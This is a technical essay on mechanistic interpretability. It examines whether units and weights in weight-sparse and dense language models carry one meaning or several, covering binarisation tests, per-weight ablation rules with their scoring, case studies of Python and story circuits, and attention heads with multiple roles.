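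The two-value test that Gao and colleagues ran on their circuits measures how much these differences in size matter. It replaces each of a node's activations with the lower of two levels if the activation is below their midpoint, and with the upper level otherwise. With levels of 0 and 4, for example, activations of 0.3 and 1.8 both become 0, while 2.5 and 6 both become 4. To choose a node's starting levels, the researchers tried cut-offs a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activations, and used the average activation on each side of the cut-off as the two levels. They kept the pair that damaged performance least. They then trained the levels while gradually changing each node from its normal behaviour to a sharp step between the two levels.

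Circuits generally survived this better when the model had more total weights but the same number of nonzero ones. Oddly, more nonzero weights also helped. Scarce connections may force units to carry more information in how strongly they activate, or larger circuits could be more tolerant because rounding errors in many nodes partly cancel out. The averages over the 20 tasks don't distinguish between these explanations.

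The binarisation test is of limited use for finding context-dependent reuse. A unit that is on for nested lists in code and for something unrelated in comments would pass because it has only two levels, while a unit that measures list depth would fail even though it has one meaning. Channel 83 has three states across all text, but the string-closing task only requires the model to distinguish two of them, so two levels should be enough there.

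A related test, from causal scrubbing, swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing and checks whether the model's performance changes. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits pass this test on some tasks but by no means all. The test can also miss reuse, because if a unit has the value 1 in two contexts but means something different in each, swapping the two values changes nothing.

### Claims about ordinary networks

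Full-text checks of ordinary dense models gave surprisingly good results in late 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in language models are understandable without any special training. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as "poles". Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two signals together, so activations of either sign can be large.

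From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and more modern models.

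As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90 per cent figure depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The same neuron seemed to have another job, which turned out to be predicting that the next word is "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it only looked at earlier text. Cammarata also describes neurons that come to respond to more things during training, such as one that began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw this neuron develop might call its meanings a single family, even though the finished neuron might look polysemantic on its own. The history explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but a label that mentions only "iy" would still be wrong about "do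 it yourself".

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), groups a neuron's activations by their causes and effects rather than by how similar the passages look. It traces which earlier neurons drive each activation and how later neurons use it, and calls each resulting group a mode. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. But the study also describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic". One neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a small sample could easily miss.

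Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that odd passages at weak activations matter less. Checking only the very strongest examples is still not enough, because the top 3 per cent of activations over a large body of text includes a huge number of varied passages.

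testingthewaters (2026) also raises the problem of narrow data in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, arguing that results like Goodfire's depend on which prompts researchers sample, but that a main reason to study models is to predict what they do in unfamiliar situations.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found a more specific version of the problem in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into groups called experts and send each token to only a few of them. A neuron in an expert looks selective partly because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, shows it a limited range of text. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The post doesn't apply this check to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on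 the token. It also reports that larger models need more neurons per token to keep the loss within the same limit: about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had one job, explaining a single prediction could therefore involve a very large number of them.

If about 90 per cent of poles in an ordinary model have one main job, "somewhat interpretable" random nodes in a weight-sparse network are not clearly an improvement. The results aren't directly comparable, since Cammarata counted neurons in a large general model and Gao and colleagues looked at residual stream reads in small models of Python code. Running the same audit on a sparse and a dense model with equal pretraining loss could settle the matter. The advantage Gao and colleagues did measure, much smaller circuits, doesn't depend on the answer.

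### One concept at a time

A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme appears to be more direct evidence against superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

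One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". Passages about passwords and passages about the Bible look unrelated, but the neuron does the same thing in both, so the activation check can also err by finding too many meanings. "John" is probably a fair label for this neuron, because the model has 32 layers and by layer 28 little remains to be done except choose the next word.

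The finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is compatible with extensive reuse across contexts. In the earlier example of twelve meanings from seven units, each shared unit has four unrelated meanings, one for each context. If the contexts never mix, no unit has two meanings at the same position, so the rate of such cases would be zero. If 1 per cent of positions mixed two contexts, the rate would be at most 1 per cent. A network with no reuse would also have a rate close to zero.

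A neuron's structure limits how it can be reused. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active, but the study rarely found this. However, positive and negative activations add opposite vectors, which can have different meanings. Later layers can also use the same vector differently depending on what else is in the residual stream. Detecting this requires comparing the neuron's effect at the same activation in two different contexts.

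## Checking when a single weight matters

A unit's activations show when it responds, but not whether the rest of the network uses the response. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test this more directly by removing one nonzero weight at a time, finding where the model's predictions change, and checking whether a short written rule can pick out those places across all kinds of text. Passing this test is better evidence than a plausible label for a neuron's strongest activations. But the test can miss reuse if a rule lists several unrelated contexts, or if each weight attached to a reused unit has only one role.

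### From a removed weight to a written rule

The project began with people inspecting examples by hand. Its early goal was to write, for each weight, a search pattern or a Python function that predicts when the weight matters (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). In the July 2026 version, a language model does the writing.

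The researchers run the network twice on a large sample of text, once intact and once with the chosen weight set to zero. At each token they calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They keep the positions with the largest divergences, just enough to cover 90 per cent of the total divergence, and give them to the language model, which proposes 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that returns true or false at every position and can use up to eight tokens on either side.

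Scoring a rule requires the average loss of four versions of the network:

- L(on), with the weight in place everywhere
- L(off), with the weight removed everywhere
- L(rule), with the weight restored only where the rule is true
- L(rest), with the weight restored only where the rule is false

From these come two fractions and a score:

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L(on)) / (L(off) − L(on))

inverse = 1 − (L(rest) − L(on)) / (L(off) − L(on))

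score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight works only where the rule is true. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight works only where the rule is false. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75, which requires recovery of at least 0.75 and inverse of at most 0.25. The rule must also be true at no more than half of all positions.

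Suppose the intact network has a loss of 2.34000, and removing a weight raises it to 2.34040. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.34006, and restoring it only everywhere else instead gives 2.34032. Recovery is then 1 − 0.00006/0.00040 = 0.85, and inverse is 1 − 0.00032/0.00040 = 0.20. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.85) and 1 − inverse (0.80), so the weight passes with 0.80. Recovery and inverse would sum to 1 if effects at different positions added up, but the sum can differ slightly because attention carries a change at one position to later ones.

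Without the limit on coverage, a rule that is true everywhere would get a perfect score, even though it doesn't identify when the weight matters. It restores the whole network, so its recovery is 1, and its opposite restores nothing, so its inverse is 0. A rule that is true at random positions scores about as high as its coverage, which the limit keeps at or below 0.5.

One of the clearest real cases is a weight in the Python model of Gao and colleagues. Removing it raises the average loss by 0.00042. Its rule is true when the current token is `import` or `from`, with a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0. The rule lists two tokens, but both begin import statements, so most people would accept this as a single role.

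### A weight with two roles

Suppose a weight has two unrelated roles, one inside strings and one inside comments. Each role accounts for half of the weight's effect on the loss. Strings make up 5 per cent of positions and comments 3 per cent, and effects at different positions add up.

| Rule | Coverage | Recovery | Inverse | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a string | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails |
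| Inside a comment | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Inside a string or a comment | 8% | 1 | 0 | 1 | Passes |

The weight has the same roles in all three rows, but the result depends on whether the language model happens to write an "or", so a pass does not prove that a weight has a single meaning. The rules in the study are short, but the median length for the Python model, 186 characters, is enough to list a dozen or more short tokens. Many of the rules are lists of tokens, such as "th", "ode" and "b".

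A rule can also pass while ignoring a smaller role completely. If the string role accounts for 80 per cent of the effect, a rule for strings alone scores 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75. A passing rule can miss any second role that accounts for up to a quarter of the total effect.

The measured shares may also differ from the true ones, because other parts of a network can offset a removal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four dense language models as they judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried about half of the effect. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 52 opposed them even in the intact model. Removing the neurons also removes this opposition, so the drop in performance understates their contribution.

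If other components made up for the same share of the damage in every context, the score would not change, because it is a ratio. Uneven compensation would distort it. Suppose a weight matters equally in strings and comments, but other components make up for 80 per cent of the damage in strings and none of it in comments. The measured effects would be in the ratio 0.2 to 1, so a rule for comments alone would score 1/1.2, or 0.83, and the weight would be mistaken for a comment weight. Ahmad and colleagues did not test single weights or sparse networks, so we don't know how often this happens to single weights in sparse networks.

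### When a list is one concept

Someone still has to judge whether a list of contexts describes one role or several, and the wording of the list is a poor guide. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons in an image classifier with formulas that join up to ten labelled concepts by AND, OR and NOT. They inspected 128 neurons and judged that 88 (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

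Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas that looked like lists of unrelated things. One neuron responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes, but its actual concept was vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for. Anyone judging by the words alone would have counted these 28 as polysemantic too, raising the share from 31 to 53 per cent.

The share of neurons that fire for unrelated concepts also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Mu and Andreas used only the top 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) included a wider range and put the share at about 85 per cent. The cutoff matters less for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, because their sample covers 90 per cent of a weight's total effect rather than only its strongest examples.

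Newer labelling tools allow several descriptions per unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a unit a set of descriptions and scores how much they differ. This would at least split a hidden "or" into separate entries. But a score based on the similarity of the descriptions would probably count cradles, buses and fire escapes as three concepts.

It is better to compare what a weight does in each context. In the example of strings and comments, a researcher could restore the weight in strings only, then in comments only, and record which predictions improve. If the weight makes a closing token more likely in both, it probably has the same role in both. If it makes a closing quotation mark more likely in strings and a new line more likely in comments, the roles differ, at least in their final effect. The published scores don't include this step. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim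 note that their rules describe when a weight is active, not what it computes.

### Reused units with single-purpose weights

Even a perfect test of individual weights could miss a unit that means different things in different contexts. In the example of twelve meanings from seven units, unit A means one thing in Python and another in German. One weight connects A to a neuron that is active only when A and the Python unit are both on. Removing that weight changes nothing in German text, because the neuron is already off there. The weight therefore has one role, "nested list in Python", and a good rule for it would pass the test. The weight from A to the German neuron would also pass, with a different rule.

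Every weight that leaves A could therefore be monosemantic while A itself is not. Someone would see the reuse only by comparing the rules for A's outgoing weights. Even then, different rules would not be enough to show reuse, because a unit with one meaning can serve different purposes. A unit for "inside a double-quoted string" might help one neuron close the string and another complete a web address. The rules for its outgoing weights would differ, but both would describe places inside double-quoted strings.

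When features share a connection as well as a unit, as they would in a shared chain of units, the connection's weight has two roles. The per-weight test is well suited to finding such chains, as long as the language model doesn't cover both roles with one list.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from four models: the sparse Python model, Pythia 70M, and two models from Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori's models, one sparse and one dense, have the same architecture and were trained on simple English stories.

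There are three ways to count the weights that pass. The most generous scores each rule on the same text the language model was given to write it. This overstates the result, because the researchers keep the best of 100 candidate rules and some will score well by chance. Suppose all the candidates for a weight have a true score of 0.6, and measurement adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.06. A single candidate reaches 0.75 about 0.6 per cent of the time, but the best of 100 does so about 46 per cent of the time.

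Scoring the chosen rule once on new text removes most of this advantage, but a weight can still pass because of a lucky sample, so the researchers scored every weight on ten separate samples of new text. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its score clears the threshold and is confidently above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Pass on new text once | Pass robustly |
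|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 5% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's pass rate is about twice the dense model's on a single sample of new text, and more than six times as high on the robust measure. Across all the models, the robust measure removes about half of the sparse models' passes and more than four-fifths of the dense models'. In the sparse models, between 85 and 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights remains when the text changes. In Pythia, 47 per cent remains, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights come from the choice of text.

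The figures in the abstracts are higher than the robust rates. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, both for a single sample of new text. The longer paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models. That range can't be the robust rate either, because its lower end is above the sparse story model's 9.6 per cent. A figure of 10 to 15 per cent is safer for judging a sparse network.

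All these rates exclude weights that are exactly zero. The paper also points out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation. This is true, but the share of parameters with an explanation would be almost as high if none of the nonzero weights had a rule.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules. Across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates on the same weights differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and the stronger models found more rules. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so a new run would probably give higher rates. The networks ranked in the same order with every model and at every threshold the researchers tried, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks is much more reliable than any single percentage.

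The text is a further complication for the Python model because its original training data is not public. The researchers instead used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. Ordinary Python datasets contain many words that were not in the model's training data, which made the strongest activations hard to interpret when Lin and colleagues displayed its neurons, so they simplified the code first. The model's loss is 2.34 on CodeParrot and 3.70 on English stories, so CodeParrot is a reasonable substitute, but it may lower the pass rate somewhat.

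Dense models can have structured weights despite their low rates. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a dense model with 67 million parameters into simple components. Each component reads from one direction and writes to another, so it usually involves many weights. The researchers found these components highly interpretable, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. A single weight may therefore be the wrong part of a dense network to examine. Training with few connections makes single weights more useful to examine, but this advantage is different from having less superposition.

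### Numbers, quotation marks and speech verbs

The paper's case studies examine a few neurons and weights more closely. One of these neurons, in the Python model, is active mostly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the pipeline wrote a separate rule for each. Some rules pick out one-digit numbers, some pick out two- or three-digit numbers, and others are more general. Judged only by its weights, this neuron has several roles.

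The most natural reading is that the network assembles one concept from parts. If numbers of different lengths are different tokens, a neuron that detects numbers in general has to collect them from several places. Nothing in the case study suggests that later layers treat three-digit numbers as anything other than numbers. But the study covers only the weights that lead into the neuron, and those would also have different rules if the network reused the neuron for two purposes. To tell assembly from reuse, we would need the rules for its outgoing weights.

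Another case is a weight in the circuit that closes strings, which keeps the model from predicting a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. When the rules could use only the current token, the best rule scored −0.98. When they could use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score was 0.83, and the weight passed.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explain that the same quotation mark can open or close a string, so the current token is not enough to tell which. This explains why the narrow rule fails, but doesn't fully explain its low score, since even a random rule would score slightly above zero. If effects at different positions are additive, a score of −0.98 means the rule selected positions where the weight does harm. The size of the jump is therefore less informative than the change from failing to passing.

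This weight depends on context without being reused for different roles. Its importance varies with earlier text, but its role is always to delay the closing mark. A researcher who looked only at the current token might think the weight behaves inconsistently, because the one fairly simple condition it depends on lies a few tokens back.

The circuit's neuron for single quotation marks has an input weight whose rule is true at a single quotation mark, or at a closing bracket after a token that contains such a mark. This rule scores 0.98 and is a reasonable description of one concept despite the "or". The best rule for another of the neuron's input weights, which concerns quoted items in lists, scores only 0.34. About two-thirds of that weight's effect occurs where that rule is false.

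The largest case study is a neuron in the sparse story model that is active on verbs such as "said", "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects, because the other 66 were too weak to measure on this text. They sorted the 20 by their rules:

| Group | Weights | Typical context |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the neuron on speech verbs | 6 | "said", "called", "shouted" |
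| Suppress it on mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed" |
| Suppress it on modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to specific words | 3 | "as", "called out", a physical action |

The paper describes these as five parallel roles, but at least ten of the weights fit a single concept. A detector for speech verbs has to exclude similar words, so the weights that suppress it on "thought" or "would" are part of its definition.

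The neuron's negative values are also less meaningful than they look. Before the activation function, its lowest values are between about −7.2 and −6.4, mostly on "is" and "are". GELU turns inputs this low into almost exactly zero, so the neuron is off on these words rather than representing a second meaning.

The weight for "as" is harder to classify. Its rule has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 mean that the weight does harm where the rule is false, so the network would do better if the weight worked only around "as". If effects at different positions add up, the benefit where the rule is true is 1.22 times the net effect, and the harm elsewhere is 0.22 times the net effect. The harm may come from interference from another use of the same channel, or from an imperfect detector. The score has no upper limit, so this harm raises it and the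 weight passes easily.

### Weights without a rule

About 85 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in the Python model, and 90 per cent in the sparse story model, have no robust rule. These figures are not the share of weights with several meanings, because a weight can lack a robust rule for other reasons, and the most common may be that its effect is too small to measure.

The effect of a single weight on the average loss ranges from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001. At the lower end, numerical noise is larger than the effect, so the score has little to do with the weight. Most of the sparse weights with larger effects do have a rule, so the interpretable weights probably account for considerably more than 15 per cent of the weights' combined effect. Dense models have few weights with large effects, which explains part of the gap between sparse and dense models, but the rules for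 those few also generalise less well to new text.

A weight's average effect can be small because larger effects cancel. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic of the virtual weights in a one-layer transformer, found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish even whether it helps on average. For example, if a weight's effect has a standard deviation of 0.001 per token and an average of 0.000001, the average reaches twice its standard error only after 4 million tokens. A weight that helped in code and hurt equally in comments would have an average effect of zero. The KL divergence would still show where the weight changes predictions, since it counts both good and bad changes, but the score would be meaningless because it is a ratio of losses.

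A weight can also look unimportant when another weight can do the same job alone, because removing just one of them changes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues deal with this in dense models by removing components in many combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. A similar test of a sparse network would apply all the passing rules at once, keeping each weight only where its own rule is true. This would be much harder to pass than 100 separate tests, because small errors in the rules could accumulate.

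The rules are also limited. A Python function over nearby tokens can't determine whether a phrase refers to a person, and it has trouble with anything that depends on distant text. The researchers found no rules that kept track of a state such as "inside an open string". The quote weight passed only because eight tokens were usually enough to approximate that state.

This limit matters more for hidden superposition than for most other questions. The contexts that would let a network reuse a unit are mostly broad, such as comments, docstrings or German text, and they often begin far more than eight tokens earlier. The test is therefore worst at describing the roles that context-dependent reuse would produce. A weight with such a role may be labelled "no rule", or it may pass because a local pattern covers three-quarters of its effect.

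The limit on coverage excludes some weights with a single but very general role. In a footnote, Drori suspects that some important nodes in the sparse story models are active almost everywhere and act like a constant bias. A weight that supports such a node might matter at 70 per cent of positions. No permitted rule could describe when it matters, even though "nearly always" would be a good description.

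The remaining weights really do have several roles, and a researcher should be able to tell them apart from the others. Noisy scores change with the sample of text. Scores in the sparse models are highly stable, which suggests that noise is not the main problem for weights with measurable effects. Scores limited by the rule language should rise when the rules can use longer context or the meaning of a passage. If a weight has two equal roles, its score should stay near 0.5 for any rule about one of them, on every sample.

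Coverage helps to identify these weights. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance if the rule is true at half of all positions. If the rule is true at only 5 per cent of them, it describes a real role that accounts for half of the effect, and the researcher still has to find where the other half occurs. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the passages that activate a neuron into groups and describes each group separately. A researcher could do something similar for a weight by setting aside the positions that the best rule explains and looking for another rule that explains the rest. A second compact rule would suggest that the weight has two roles, and comparing its effect on predictions in both contexts would then show whether the roles are related.

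## Checking how attention changes the role of a unit

Removing a weight shows where it matters, but the effect of a weight in an attention head also depends on how strongly the head attends to each position, which the model computes anew for each input. On a text of 256 tokens, one head in the transformers of Gao and colleagues computes 32,896 attention strengths, one for each position paired with itself or an earlier position. None of these count towards L0, so the limit on weights doesn't directly stop a head from using one channel for different purposes in different places.

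### One channel, many sources

A value channel reads the same residual channels through the same few weights at every position. Attention determines which positions' readings reach the current token. Suppose a residual channel is +1 on a token that creates a set and −1 on a token that creates a string. A value channel with one input weight and one output weight can then carry the type of any variable in the file to the current token, if the head attends to the right token. Without attention, 50 variables would need 50 such channels. The queries and keys still have to distinguish the variables, so the actual reduction is smaller.

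This is not necessarily superposition. If the receiving channel always means "the type of the variable named here", it has one meaning, whichever variable that is. The channel is reused across contexts if the attended tokens hold unrelated information. For example, the residual channel might mark types in assignments and something else in comments. The head would bring either fact to the same receiving channel, and later layers would need the context to distinguish them.

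### Looking up a variable's type

In one of the Python tasks, the code defines a variable `current` as either a set (`current = set()`) or a string (`current = ""`). When the name appears again, the model has to choose between `.add`, which works on sets, and `+=`, which works on strings. The name is the same in both versions, so the model has to look back at the definition.

Gao and colleagues inspected the circuit and believe it works in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` into the `set()` or `""` token through a single value channel. Then, when the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as a query and the copied name as a key. This head therefore attends to the `set()` or `""` token and copies the type from there to the end of the text.

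The signal for the name means something different at each position:

| Position | Meaning of the signal for `current` |
|---|---|
| `current` in the assignment | This token is `current` |
| `set()` or `""` | `current` appeared just before this token |
| `current` at the end | This token is `current`, so look for its type |

Whether this counts as reuse depends on where the model stores the copied name. If it uses separate residual channels for a token's own name and the name before it, each channel has one meaning. If it uses the same channels, the layer-6 head's keys don't distinguish the two, so the head will also attend to uses of `current` that hold no type. If it attended equally to the `set()` token and three uses of the name, the type would arrive at a quarter of its full strength. Sharing would make the circuit worse at its task, so separate channels seem more likely, but comparing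 the activations at these positions would be a better test.

A label based on this task alone would also be too narrow for the layer-4 value channel. Within the task, the channel appears to carry "the variable that this value belongs to". But a head that attends to recent tokens probably also copies `current` forward from `print(current)`, which assigns nothing. The label "`current` appeared recently" would cover both cases.

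Some common tests, such as activation patching, would miss the name signal completely. In patching, a researcher runs two slightly different prompts and swaps activations between them. In another version of this task, the variable's name changes from pair to pair, but both prompts in a pair use the same name. Swapping the name signal within a pair therefore changes nothing, and the part of the circuit that carries it looks irrelevant. Gao and colleagues give this example to explain why they preferred mean ablation. For the same reason, a test for changing roles has to vary the context as well as the answer.

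### Counting brackets by averaging

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up. The attention head containing this value channel has queries close to zero and constant keys, so it attends about equally to every token so far. It therefore averages the open-bracket signal over those tokens and writes the result to residual channel 1249, where a larger value indicates deeper nesting.

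A head in layer 4 then turns this value into a yes-or-no answer. It uses channel 1249 as its query. It also has an attention sink, an extra learned term that competes with the tokens for attention and lets the head attend to almost nothing. Suppose the sink has a score of 6, and a single key has a score of 4 in a flat list and 8 in a nested one. The key then gets 12 per cent of the attention in the flat list and 88 per cent in the nested one. In the real circuit, the head writes a clearly positive value to channel 1079 only for nested lists, which favours `]]`.

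An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 0.15 for predicting `]]`:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
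| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the full, unpruned model. On long nested lists, the value in channel 1249 shrinks and the model stops predicting `]]`. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets makes the model predict `]]` after a flat list. Long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability, so this weakness is not specific to sparse models.

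A value of 0.10 in channel 1249 could come from a flat list of 10 tokens or a nested list of 20. A later layer could use the length of the text to tell these apart and recover the true depth, but the errors on long lists suggest that the model doesn't do this, at least not reliably. Channel 1249 therefore seems to have one meaning, roughly "the density of opening brackets so far", rather than a meaning that changes with context. This density is a poor measure of nesting depth outside short lists.

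The label "nesting depth" fits the task well, but only "density of opening brackets" predicts the errors. A full-text check could find the better label if it included long lists and stray brackets. Even so, the circuit as described above does not fully explain how the model closes lists. It leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which add 1,217 edges to the 283 that connect the main channels to the rest of the network.

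Attention heads that average over the text can also produce the context signals that reuse requires. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) combines six first-layer heads that spread their attention broadly in GPT-2 Small, a dense model with 124 million parameters. Their joint output is close to a weighted average over the preceding tokens. Hundreds of first-layer neurons respond to properties of this average, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by words such as "colour" and "color". A later layer could use such a neuron to give another unit a different meaning in each kind of text, though Gibson's results don't show that any layer does.

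### Heads with several roles

Dense models have many heads that do different things in different contexts. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes an early example, a head whose behavior changes within the same prompt. Sometimes it acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Elsewhere it attends to the previous few tokens, or from one new line to another with a larger indentation.

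All three behaviours affect the model's predictions. Forcing the head, at the one position where its attention mattered, to look only at the start of the text reduced the share of correct predictions from 93 to 25 per cent on induction prompts, from 100 to 80 per cent on previous-token prompts, and from 100 to 4 per cent on indentation prompts.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, where each direction ideally represents one feature. For each head, they inspected the ten directions most closely associated with it. They found only 14 heads where all ten were closely related, and so estimate that about 90 per cent of the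 heads have at least two roles.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed this for one head without the autoencoder. The head helps copy digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. Removing it increased the loss on both tasks more than removing any of the other 11 heads in its layer. For the other heads, the estimate depends on human judgement about which directions are related. They note that they may have missed a broader pattern in some heads, and that ten directions are too few to prove that a head has only one role.

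Both of these problems appear in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad range of text, it also joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so it probably has three roles.

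Another head had seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and different sets of features were active in different uses. But the head always appeared to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess is that this head has a single, fairly general role, though they are not fully convinced.

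*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a few heads in models such as EuroLLM and Gemma 3 where modifying the attention improved results on several different translation problems. The paper suggests that these heads contribute something common to all of the problems. If so, counting tasks would overstate the number of roles these heads have.

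The 90 per cent estimate for GPT-2's heads doesn't apply to the units of a sparse network. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 value channels and can write unrelated results in separate directions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. A polysemantic neuron or single value channel does require superposition, because it writes in only one direction and other units are needed to distinguish its meanings. In a sparse network, a head with several roles could in principle use separate channels for each.

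All the channels in a head share one attention pattern. If a head uses channel 1 for years and channel 2 for line breaks, then when the head attends to part of a year, channel 2 still delivers whatever it reads there. Unless that reading is zero, later layers have to ignore it or use the context to interpret it. A researcher who finds a head with several roles in a sparse network should therefore check each channel during all of the head's roles, not only the one the channel seems to serve.

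### Features spread across heads

Conversely, one feature may be spread across several heads, so that no single head looks responsible for it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy version of this, in which a model with two heads is trained to reproduce the combined effect of five artificial heads, each with its own attention patterns and value-output weights. The model packs the five into two in a regular geometric arrangement, much as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues pack features into too few dimensions.

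Superposition appeared mainly when the value-output weights of the five original heads were sparse rather than dense. These weights belonged to the original heads, not to the two that replaced them, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that weight-sparse training encourages superposition across heads.

Suppose each original head has w nonzero value-output weights, and no two heads have them in the same positions. Five separate heads then need 5w weights, while two replacement heads that each contain a share of all five need 10w. This kind of superposition uses fewer heads but more weights, so a limit on nonzero weights should discourage it, just as it discourages spreading a feature over several residual channels.

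There is also some evidence from a real language model. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could use a mixture of the layer's heads. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. The researchers say this moderately increased their belief in superposition across heads.

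In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". To prevent this, the researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. Gao and colleagues attribute the lack of simple attention circuits in that study to superposition across heads.

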